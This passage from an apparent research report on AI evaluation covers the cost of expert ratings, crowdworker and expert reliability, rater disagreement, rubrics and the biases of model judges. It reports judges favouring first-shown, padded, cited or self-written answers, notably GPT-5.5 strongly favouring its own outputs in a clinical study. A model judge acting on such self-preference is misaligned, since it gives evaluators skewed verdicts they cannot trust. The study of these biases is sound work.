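A grade on a scale carries more information than a yes or a preference, which may explain part of the gap. But these numbers depend on effect sizes from a small study that interviewed five participants per method, and a different set of answers could change them a lot. They also conflict with *JudgmentBench*, where pairwise comparison did better than a rubric, though the two studies used different material and a rubric is not a rating scale. An evaluator would do better to run a small pilot on their own prompts than to rely on either study.

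Long sessions can also lower the quality of judgments. Three of the five participants who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some of the group began to skim texts that looked alike. Skimming reduces the cost per judgment but probably increases V_rater.

### Why the cost rises as models improve

Cheaper models barely reduce the cost of an evaluation, because generating the answers is already a tiny part of it. GPT-5's deliverables cost 76 cents each to produce and $86 each to review for the first time. Zeinali and colleagues' figures imply that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 did the same kind of task for about $1.92. Even if generation were free, an evaluator who uses expert raters would save only a percent or two. Cheap generation does increase the amount of material to judge, because a developer can produce a new set of answers from every version of a model.

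Longer tasks take longer to judge. A first GDPval review took 109 minutes, or 27% of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the work. If that ratio held for a 40-hour project, one judgment would take about 11 hours. METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every few months, and evaluators have begun to build longer tests to match. Artificial Analysis now gives 15% of its main index to simulated business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of source files. Models grade the parts of these projects that require judgment.

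An expert needed days to review each of the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which suggests that the ratio does not fall for long projects. It might still fall where a rater can check key results without retracing all the work.

Differences between leading models are also shrinking, and halving the difference quadruples the number of judgments needed. In the original GDPval results, GPT-4o's deliverables beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, and GPT-5's did so 39.0% of the time. If judgments are independent, about 20 per model would give an interval narrow enough to exclude a difference of zero. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, that model won or tied 84.9% of the time, against 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The same calculation gives about 2,900 judgments per model for the 1.9-point gap between the two OpenAI models. A study of that size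 would still miss a true gap of 1.9 points about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many judgments.

Testing both models on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the comparison would still be harder than it was in 2025. Raters may also become less consistent as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

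When models win or tie 85% of the time against a professional, most comparisons have the same outcome and do little to show which model is better. To counter the shrinking gaps, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professional's deliverable with work from increasingly strong models. Comparing two models of similar quality directly avoids the ceiling on win rates, but raters then have to detect smaller differences in quality.

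Raters also have to be qualified to detect errors. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks for the full GDPval set, and required at least four years in the occupation, an interview, a background check and a quiz. As models improve, raters need more expertise to be useful. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared professional writing with the output of three models, none of them the best available, and found that a model's text was better in 10.5% of cases. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, so the number of qualified raters may fall more slowly than the number of people who can outperform the model. But a rater who misses a subtle legal or medical error will prefer the more polished answer, and such errors get harder to spot as the rest of the work improves.

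### Choosing which answers people rate

Human ratings are wasted on prompts where the result is obvious in advance. Suppose two versions of a model give word-for-word identical answers to 800 of 1,000 prompts. Those pairs are ties, so raters need to read only the other 200, which saves 80% of the ratings without losing any information. If the new version wins 60% of the 200 and loses 40%, its net lead is 20 points on those prompts and 0.2 × 20 = 4 points over the whole set.

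Usually nobody knows which pairs are equal, so a program has to predict it. The evaluator can then send raters half of the pairs that are likely to differ, each with a weight of 2, and one in twenty of the rest, each with a weight of 20. Without the weights, the score would overrepresent prompts whose pairs are likely to differ and would not represent D, the prompt distribution. If the predictions are poor, a few pairs with a weight of 20 can swing the result, and the estimate may be noisier than one from a plain random sample.

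Unell and colleagues measured the savings from a related method, Metric Match, on a narrower problem. They wanted to find out how well a model judge's scores correlate with human scores when the evaluator can afford human ratings for only some of the answers. The method works as follows:

1. The judge and several other models score every answer, which is cheap.
2. A program calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the full set.
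3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the evaluator can afford, and repeats the calculation on each.
4. It picks the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full set, and people rate only those answers.

The aim is to avoid an unlucky sample. A subset that is misleading about how the judge compares with other models is probably also misleading about how the judge compares with people.

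Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. These figures are consistent because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it by 18.7% would normally take about 50% more ratings. On a medical dataset, the method saved up to $1,041.67 in expert pay.

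Metric Match depends on the other models making different mistakes from the judge. If they all miss the same kind of medical mistake, their scores will correlate well on every subset, and the program won't favor subsets that contain the mistake. To make the typical error smaller, Unell and colleagues also gave up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average. Metric Match beat random selection 84% of the time when estimating the judge's correlation with people, but only about 65% of the time when the evaluator just had to decide whether that correlation was above a set threshold.

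These savings apply to checking a judge, which is a different problem from ranking models by human preference. Even if a similar method cut the ratings needed for a ranking by a third, the saving would soon disappear as models improved and the gaps between them narrowed. If the gap between two models shrank from 2 points to 1.6, ranking them with the new method would take about as many ratings as the original gap required without it.

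## How reliable crowdworkers and experts are

The cheapest way to buy human judgments is to post the task on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people called crowdworkers do small jobs for small payments. Experts are people whose training or job is relevant to the text, such as translators for translations or doctors for medical advice. They usually cost more, and it isn't obvious in advance how much better their judgments will be.

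### Comparing crowdworkers with experts

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska and colleagues tested crowdworkers and experts on stories whose quality the researchers could predict. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit story-writing forum, each with the opening of a story a person had written for it. They had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write openings for the same prompts. Three raters scored each opening from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Many of GPT-2's stories quickly strayed from the prompt, so a careful reader should have marked them down.

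The team posted the human stories on three different days, each time to new crowdworkers, and posted the GPT-2 stories separately. In another run, workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories.

| Raters | Coherence (human / GPT-2) | Relevance (human / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story each | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
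| Crowdworkers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| English teachers | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

A researcher who had posted the human stories only on the third day would have concluded that GPT-2 stuck to the prompt as well as people did. The teachers saw a large difference in how well the stories stuck to the prompt. They scored GPT-2's stories and the human ones about equally on grammar, which is fair because GPT-2's sentences were generally grammatical.

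Many of the workers barely read the stories they rated. Mechanical Turk reports how long each task took, but workers often open several tasks at once, which inflates the figure. Karpinska and colleagues measured the gaps between submissions instead. One worker with a reported average of six minutes per story had actually averaged 22 seconds. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds eliminated about 42% of the ratings. Admitting only workers with excellent approval records hardly helped, because the people who post tasks rarely reject bad work, so nearly everyone has an excellent record.

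Besides having more expertise, the teachers had read 200 human stories before they saw any by GPT-2, while most crowdworkers saw only one kind of story. When crowdworkers saw both kinds side by side, the gaps they reported between them were 60% to 70% as wide as the teachers'. Much of the teachers' advantage may therefore have come from being able to compare the two. Even so, the teachers were good value, since they cost $187.50 for 200 stories, against $144 for crowdworkers.

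GPT-2 wrote badly by today's standards, and good text is harder to rate. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using translations by people and by the top systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowdworkers had given a human translation the lowest score of the nine they rated.

Those workers had compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese original, so the method may have been at fault. Freitag and colleagues therefore had new crowdworkers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh of ten, with all ten averages between 4.83 and 5.11. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, with averages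 of 4.34 and 4.29, while the best machine translation averaged 4.03.

For English to German, Freitag and colleagues included a translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind a couple of machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

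This study treats the professionals' judgments as the standard, so its results may only show that professionals agree with each other. But a separate pool of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving a grade, produced nearly the same rankings. Most of the automatic metrics in the competition matched this second pool's ranking better than WMT's own human ratings did. Anyone who used the WMT ratings to decide which metric to trust would therefore have judged most of the metrics against ratings less accurate than the metrics themselves.

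Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, added language models to the comparison. They took 14 published political science studies that sorted texts into two classes, such as texts about taxes and all others, and sampled 100 texts from each study. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled every text, as did 13 models. Each of 165 crowdworkers labelled 20 texts from one study.

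In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their chance-corrected agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did in both sets of studies.

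The comparison was somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers. The students had checked and revised the labelling instructions, which GPT-5.5 had helped to draft, while the crowdworkers had not seen them before. Sorting texts into two classes is also a closed task, and models that do it well may still be poor judges of a hotel's reply to a guest. But crowdworkers did worse in all three studies, each of which used a different kind of material.

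### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

A crowdworker can now paste the task into a chatbot and submit its verdict. This is especially harmful when the evaluator wants human labels in order to check a model judge. Suppose the judge agrees with real human labels 70% of the time and with labels from chatbots 95% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from chatbots, the evaluator will measure an agreement of

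0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.775

and conclude that the judge is closer to people than it is.

It is unclear how common this is in 2026. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and ran several checks for bots, though a determined worker could still retype the text or photograph the screen. Their workers did not agree with the students as well as the models did, which is weak evidence that most of them were not relaying a good model's answers. Workers who secretly use a good model may look like unusually reliable raters, which would make them hard to catch through quality control.

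### Raters who contradict themselves

People often change their minds when asked to rate the same thing again. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating even when the second request came soon after the first. Ratings at either end of the scale were more stable than those in the middle.

Experts also change their scores when they rate the same work again. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), specialists from language research and the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, then rescored some of them about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. These percentages would fit a sample of eight scores, so the exact rate means little.

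Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers rescore 60 stories without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of the teachers disagreed with their own earlier rating. The team had picked the stories on which the teachers differed most, so the rate on ordinary stories was probably lower.

Self-contradiction limits how well different raters can agree. If a rater who compares the same two answers twice reverses the verdict 20% of the time, two raters with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also disagree 20% of the time. If they actually disagree 29% of the time, only nine percentage points are left to be explained by differences in knowledge, taste or strictness. An evaluator can measure self-contradiction by repeating a few items in each rater's batch, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first verdict.

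The simplest remedy is to average several ratings. Elangovan and colleagues also suggest a method from recommendation systems that keeps a person's repeated ratings of an item only if they are close together, then uses the mildest. Using the mildest rating makes sense for recommendations, where it has little effect on what the system suggests, but in an evaluation it would pull scores towards the middle of the scale and could hide real differences between models.

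### Raters who contradict each other

Two raters can agree on most items and still agree little on the items that matter. In one study by Nakamura and colleagues, students marked whether each text concerned commercial issues. Pairs agreed on 90.0% of the texts on average, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.372.

The two figures together imply that the students applied the "commercial" label to only about 9% of the texts. With two raters who each mark 9 of 100 texts, the counts would look like this:

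| | Rater B: commercial | Rater B: not commercial |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: commercial** | 4 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not commercial** | 5 | 86 |

They agree on 4 + 86 = 90 texts. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836 of them, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

Nearly all the agreement comes from the 86 texts that neither rater marked. Of the 14 texts that at least one rater marked, both marked four. In a study of texts about fiscal policy, where the label was much more common, raw agreement was slightly lower, at 88.0%, but alpha was higher, at 0.734.

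The same thing happens with rare faults in a model's answers. Two raters who agree on 90% of replies might still flag mostly different ones for "promises a refund that the hotel does not give". Kappa is also unstable when the label is rare. If rater B had marked one more of rater A's nine texts, kappa would have risen from 0.39 to about 0.48. An evaluator who cares about a rare fault should therefore measure agreement on a sample with extra examples of it.

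Training annotators does not guarantee that they will agree. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to classify the opinions in TED talks as expressing feelings, judging people's behaviour or appraising things, but they still did not reach high agreement. None was a native English speaker, which may have contributed, but the categories are also hard to tell apart.

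Low agreement on single items matters less when comparing averages. The teachers in Karpinska's study agreed no better than chance on which stories within each group were more likable, with an alpha of −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's. Yet they gave the human stories an average score of 3.69 and GPT-2's 2.96, a gap far too large to be luck. Low agreement is a more serious problem when the evaluator needs a trustworthy label for each answer, for example to check a model judge.

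### Studies that nobody can repeat

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) tried to rerun past human evaluations but could hardly begin. They collected 177 papers published in two leading venues for language research between 2018 and 2022. Dropping papers that did not suit the project, including those that needed specialists such as doctors or more than about $2,000 in payments to raters, left 116.

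Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of them. When the team wrote to the authors, 39% replied, and only 20 could supply enough detail for the team to continue. Many authors had left their student posts and had not kept the files.

Five of the six experiments the team finally chose had flaws, errors or bugs, some serious enough to make the conclusions unreliable.

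Elangovan and colleagues cite this work for the claim that less than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable. That is a little too strong, because the figure covers only what outsiders could repeat using public information. Nobody can check most of the other 95%. This doesn't mean their conclusions were wrong, but it is a serious problem for any metric or model judge that researchers have validated against such ratings.

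Karpinska and colleagues repeated their experiment. They posted the same human stories under the same conditions on three days, and the average likability rating went from 3.37 to 3.73 and back to 3.42. Agreement on grammar fell from 0.21 to −0.03, then rose to 0.18. The result with teachers was more consistent. Three other teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher for coherence, relevance and likability.

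The form of the question can also change the result. When Popp and colleagues used four rating methods on the same answers from four models, GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other three varied. With only five people per method, some of this variation may come from differences between the people rather than between the methods.

CiTIUS's *ReproHum*, a page from a research centre in Santiago de Compostela, describes a larger project under way, with more than 50 coordinated reproductions planned across several laboratories. After their poor results in 2023, Belz and colleagues redesigned the project to standardise each experiment, correct its flaws where necessary and run the new version twice. This measures how repeatable a properly run evaluation is, but it can't confirm that the original result was right.

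Researchers' habits may be improving. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) followed researchers' views and experience over time and found a general movement towards better practice.

### Biases and their remedies

More raters reduce random error, but they don't help with a bias that most raters share.

Raters tend to mistake fluency for truth, and Elangovan and colleagues explain this bias with findings from psychology. A well-written answer is easy to take in, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that the answer is true. Their good overall impression then spreads to their scores for separate qualities such as accuracy, which psychologists call the halo effect. When raters grade accuracy from 1 to 5, a model's smooth writing may therefore lead researchers to conclude that it is as accurate as a doctor. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine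 of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals used this kind of scale for correctness and completeness.

One way to make ratings more reliable is to split a model's answer into atomic facts, claims small enough to be either right or wrong, and check each one separately. For example, "The clinic opens on Saturdays and treats children free" contains two atomic facts. A rater who has to look up each claim is less able to rely on a general impression.

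There is only indirect evidence that splitting an answer into parts makes accuracy scores depend less on how well it is written. The professionals in Freitag's study ranked the free paraphrase above the machine translations when they marked every error, but they did the same when they used a simple scale, so their expertise may have mattered more than the method. A proper test would give raters the same facts in smooth and clumsy prose and check whether splitting the answer reduces the difference in their accuracy scores.

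Raters can give too much weight to whichever answer they read first. Suppose two models are equally good, but being shown first raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If model A's answer always appears first, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If a program randomizes the order, A wins 60% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 40% of the rest, which averages to the correct 50%. The program also has to shuffle the labels so that "Answer 1" doesn't always come from the same model.

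Varying the order cancels out the advantage of going first, as long as that advantage is equally large for both models. It also has to be implemented correctly. Popp and colleagues randomised the order of texts and questions, but a technical error left the questions in a fixed order for one of their four methods.

Order also matters across a whole session. The teachers in Karpinska's study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Practice items would help, but there is direct evidence for showing a human-written text next to the model's. Workers scored the human stories at most 0.27 points higher than GPT-2's for relevance when the two were shown separately, and 0.79 points higher when they were shown together.

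A longer answer looks more thorough, and sometimes it is. *JudgmentBench* reversed the difference in length between legal answers, which helps to show how much length matters. To keep length from affecting the scores, an evaluator can make the answers equally long. Karpinska and colleagues did this by cutting every human and GPT-2 story to at most 150 words. But cutting is a poor choice when a good answer needs the space, because it penalises the model that used the space well.

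A confident tone probably affects raters in much the same way as fluency. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which statements from native speakers seemed truer than statements in a foreign accent, so the way a claim is delivered affects whether people believe it. A model that writes "The clinic is closed on Sunday" will sound better informed than one that adds "but please check, because the hours may have changed", even though the second answer is more useful if the hours have changed.

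Checking claims one at a time should help here too, as should rating separately whether the answer's wording is as confident as the evidence allows. This is only a reasonable guess, since none of the experiments above varied tone while keeping the facts the same. It would be easy to test, because a language model can rewrite the same answer in a confident and a hesitant tone.

### Disagreement as error or as opinion

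Evaluators usually treat disagreement between raters as noise. They take the majority verdict or the average and, if the noise is too great, hire more raters or train them better. Lin and colleagues object that experts may disagree because they apply different but equally reasonable standards. One investor might care most about whether a product is new, and another about whether anyone will buy it. A majority vote would discard a legitimate opinion.

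Lin and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the scores of nine experts. Without any information about the individual expert, it predicted the exact score 34% of the time for one expert and 2% of the time for another. So the experts scored differently, but two experts who rank every proposal in the same order would also produce this result if one were stricter. The experts also changed many of their own scores after three months, so part of the apparent difference of opinion may be inconsistency.

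Nakamura and colleagues instead blame ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. They found that raters of all kinds disagreed about the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and about 66% of the time when those two were split. The crowdworkers were also more divided on texts that divided the students, whereas pure carelessness would have spread the disagreements more evenly.

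However, the divisive texts may still have a correct label. Students also disagree most about the hardest questions in a maths exam, and those have correct answers.

Stronger evidence comes from the study of how officials discussed an adversary's domestic politics, for which Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had developed the new rules themselves and were labelling the same texts a second time, so familiarity probably accounts for some of the gain. But agreement between the students and several models, which had no memory of the first round, also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64, so much of the original disagreement must have been about what the question meant.

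Karpinska's two teachers met to discuss the stories they had scored differently. They found that some scores were simple mistakes and others came from not knowing a fact the story relied on. One teacher had marked slang down as bad grammar, while the other had accepted it because it suited the prompt. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. They still disagreed on the rest because one teacher was stricter than the other.

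How to handle disagreement between raters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If raters disagree about whether the hotel's reply promises a refund, someone should reread it and settle the question, but if they disagree about whether it is too formal, they may just have different preferences. Suppose 60% of guests prefer a formal version and 40% a warmer one. Taking a majority vote on every reply would give the formal version a win rate of 100%, when the useful result is 60%. That result also depends on who the raters are, so they need to resemble the hotel's guests, just as the prompts need to resemble the guests' messages.

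When nobody can settle the contested cases, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the share of acceptable replies as a range. If 60 of 100 replies are clearly acceptable, 25 are clearly not and 15 are disputed, the share is between 60% and 75%. With many disputed cases, the range becomes too wide to rank similar models, a problem that a single number would hide.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

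Raters who agree on each part of a reply can still disagree on the overall verdict, because they may weigh the parts differently. Suppose one reply to the hotel guest is accurate but curt, and another is warm but leaves out the phone number it refers to. Two raters may see the same strengths and faults and still prefer different replies. If the evaluator instead asks "Is the phone number there?" and "Does the reply apologise?", both raters will give the same answers, and the evaluator then decides how much each criterion counts.

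In Freitag's error-marking method, professional translators highlighted each error and gave it a category and a severity. A minor error added 1 point to the score in most categories, a major error added 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse added 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases scored 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The researchers tried several weights for major errors and chose the one that best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

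The translators still differed in how strict they were. For Chinese to English, the harshest of the six gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although each rated a similar amount of output from every system. Freitag and colleagues recommend having the same people rate the same passages for all systems where possible, so that a strict rater affects every system equally.

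They also argue that error marking separates close systems better than a simple scale does. Their example is a pair of Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the scale but clearly further apart in error points. But the two measures have different ranges, and relative to the spread between the best and worst machines, the gap was about 29% on the scale and 35% in error points, only a small improvement.

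Yes-or-no criteria can produce far higher agreement. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, presents 200 professional tasks that depend on reading images such as blueprints, charts and X-rays. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including solving it and writing a rubric. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each stating the value or feature that a correct deliverable must have.

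For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently marked a model's deliverable against the rubric. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the criteria (Fleiss' kappa was 0.996), so two experts marking a full rubric of 71 criteria would disagree roughly once every seven deliverables. A model judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of the criteria.

In GDPval, which also uses professional work, experts who judged whole deliverables agreed only 71% of the time. They had to decide which of two deliverables was better, so each weighed accuracy, completeness and presentation in their own way. The MKA experts had to check, for example, whether a spreadsheet contained a particular figure, and Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity for this reason. The MKA experts' higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they were better raters.

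The choice of criteria also matters. To concentrate on substance, the MKA team kept only criteria that the rubrics weighted at 3 or more out of 5, and removed some redundant ones that strong deliverables passed. The less important criteria, such as minor formatting checks, might have produced more disagreement. Correcting for chance does not close the gap between the two benchmarks, since GDPval's 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.42, ignoring ties. The MKA experts might well agree no more often than GDPval's experts did if asked which of two deliverables they would rather send to a client.

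In MKA, most of the room for disagreement is in writing the rubric, before the rating begins. One expert decided what to check and a second reviewed the task. Another pair might have chosen different criteria or weights, and the 0.996 doesn't measure how much that would change the scores.

A rubric also gives no credit or penalty for anything its author did not think of. A report could contain every required figure but bury its main conclusion, or include a false claim that no criterion covers. All three experts would mark the same criteria as met, even if none of them would accept it from a colleague.

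Experts may judge partly by standards that they can't put into words. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to describe how they scored proposals, then gave these descriptions to the model that was imitating the experts. Its predictions got worse for seven experts and better for only one. But the experts wrote the descriptions after scoring, and the model may have been too weak to use them. In Nakamura's study, two models of about the same size also did worse when the instructions became more detailed.

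Criteria that produce high agreement can even fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Raters will agree almost perfectly on a criterion that every answer meets, but that criterion won't help rank the answers. Similarly, the rubric criteria in *JudgmentBench* rarely separated one answer from another. An evaluator can guard against this by also asking the same raters for an overall preference. When the preferred answer has the lower rubric score, the rater's reasons may reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks.

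## Using models as judges, and how many human labels that saves

A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions, a user's request and one or more answers to it. The model outputs its verdict as text, and a program extracts the grade.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for model judges. A judge making a pairwise comparison returns "A", "B" or "tie", while one grading a single answer returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference answer, which can help even when the judge wrote it. In 20 gradings of maths answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, but only 3 times when the prompt included its own solution, written before it saw the answers.

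The prompt for judging the hotel's reply might contain the guest's complaint, the refund policy, the reply, and the question of whether the reply follows the policy. A good judge will classify "We will return the cost of your first night" as a refund without a list of phrases to match. The judge's usefulness depends on how often its verdicts match a careful person's.

### Early comparisons with human raters

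In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) closely followed the story experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, but had four language models rate the stories alongside three English teachers. The teachers preferred the human stories to GPT-2's, as did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. The other two models showed no clear preference for the human stories. For relevance to the prompt, the teachers' average scores out of 5 were 3.35 for the human stories and 2.38 for GPT-2's, and ChatGPT's were 3.29 and 2.02.

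Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. The rank correlation between the teachers' scores and those of text-davinci-003 ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. This was partly due to noise in the human scores, since the teachers barely agreed with each other on some of these qualities.

Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

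Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed 63% of the time. The six models also differed greatly in quality, which made many comparisons easy. GPT-4's agreement with people was close to 100% for the pairs of models furthest apart in quality, but only about 70% for the closest pairs.

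*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a broader test, found lower agreement. It collected answers from 32 models on 11 kinds of task and had four people judge each pair of answers. One person matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. The best model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 66.2%. GPT-4 reached only 59.4%, slightly less than the word-overlap metric ROUGE at 60.3%, but ROUGE used a human-written reference that the models didn't have. With the same reference in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 62.6% and Llama 67.9%.

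### Comparisons with experts in 2026

In the best recent results, model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three questions about proposed laws, including whether each law was valid. The judges' kappa with the experts was between 0.77 and 0.84, and on every question it was within the range found between pairs of experts.

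Model judges matched human raters less closely on other tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a model judge scored 60 records of AI agents planning experiments. The experts' scores correlated at 0.727 with each other, but at only 0.407 and 0.535 with the judge's. With so few records, the confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists and three leading models make the same blind comparisons of answers to doctors' questions. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists on which AI was best, but not on how the others ranked. Their average rank correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the judges into a panel did not help, and the panel's correlation was −0.067.

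A panel of models cancels out errors only if its members make different ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found evidence that models share many errors. When the open model OLMo 2 32B compared replies to hateful posts, its average agreement (kappa) was 0.390 with other models but 0.107 with experts. Checking one judge against another may therefore measure their shared preferences.

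Small faults are especially hard for model judges to find. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared four models with professional annotators, measuring the overlap between the translation errors they marked on a scale from 0 to 1. For minor errors, the overlap was 0.33 between two annotators, but only 0.12 to 0.17 between the models and the annotators. For major errors, it was 0.45 between annotators and 0.31 to 0.43 between the models and the annotators. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better. But as translation systems improve, comparisons between them depend increasingly on minor errors.

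### Biases and the cost of removing them

Model judges share some biases with human raters. To measure the effect of position, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0%. This was a hard test because the answers were very similar. An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and count a win only if the verdicts match. The evaluator can instead randomise the order, as with human raters, which needs no extra calls.

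To test for a bias towards longer answers, the team took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

A judge's bias towards its own outputs is harder to establish, because those outputs may deserve their high ratings. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 a 25% higher one. But they also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to settle the question. In the 2026 clinical study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which helps to explain its negative correlation with the specialists. Using a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but not the preferences that models share.

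Removing a bias can also make a judge less able to detect real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (September 2026) studied judges that favour answers with visible citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They made 200 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but only one had source titles and citation markers, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Adding ordinary text had a weaker effect, so length alone did not explain the preference.

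Zhao and colleagues then used increasingly strict prompts that told the judges to ignore citations. This removed the bias, so they tried the same prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but the cited one left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

| Judge | Complete answer chosen, second-strictest prompt | Complete answer chosen, strictest prompt |
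|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 11–15% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 79.0% | 11–15% |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed here | 2.0% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, and the second-strictest told the judges to put correctness first, which encourages ties when both conclusions are correct. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so an evaluator who checked only such cases would have missed the problem.

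A two-step method solved most of the problem. The first call turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, without the citations, and the second call compares the records. With this method, the three judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from the first call, because its records already list what is missing.

With GPT-5.5, the method cost about $20 per 1,000 comparisons, or two cents each, which is 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. Popp and colleagues paid about 44 euro cents for a human comparison of short answers. The larger problem is that the method removes only one bias, which the evaluator must already know about.

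### Why high agreement can produce a wrong ranking

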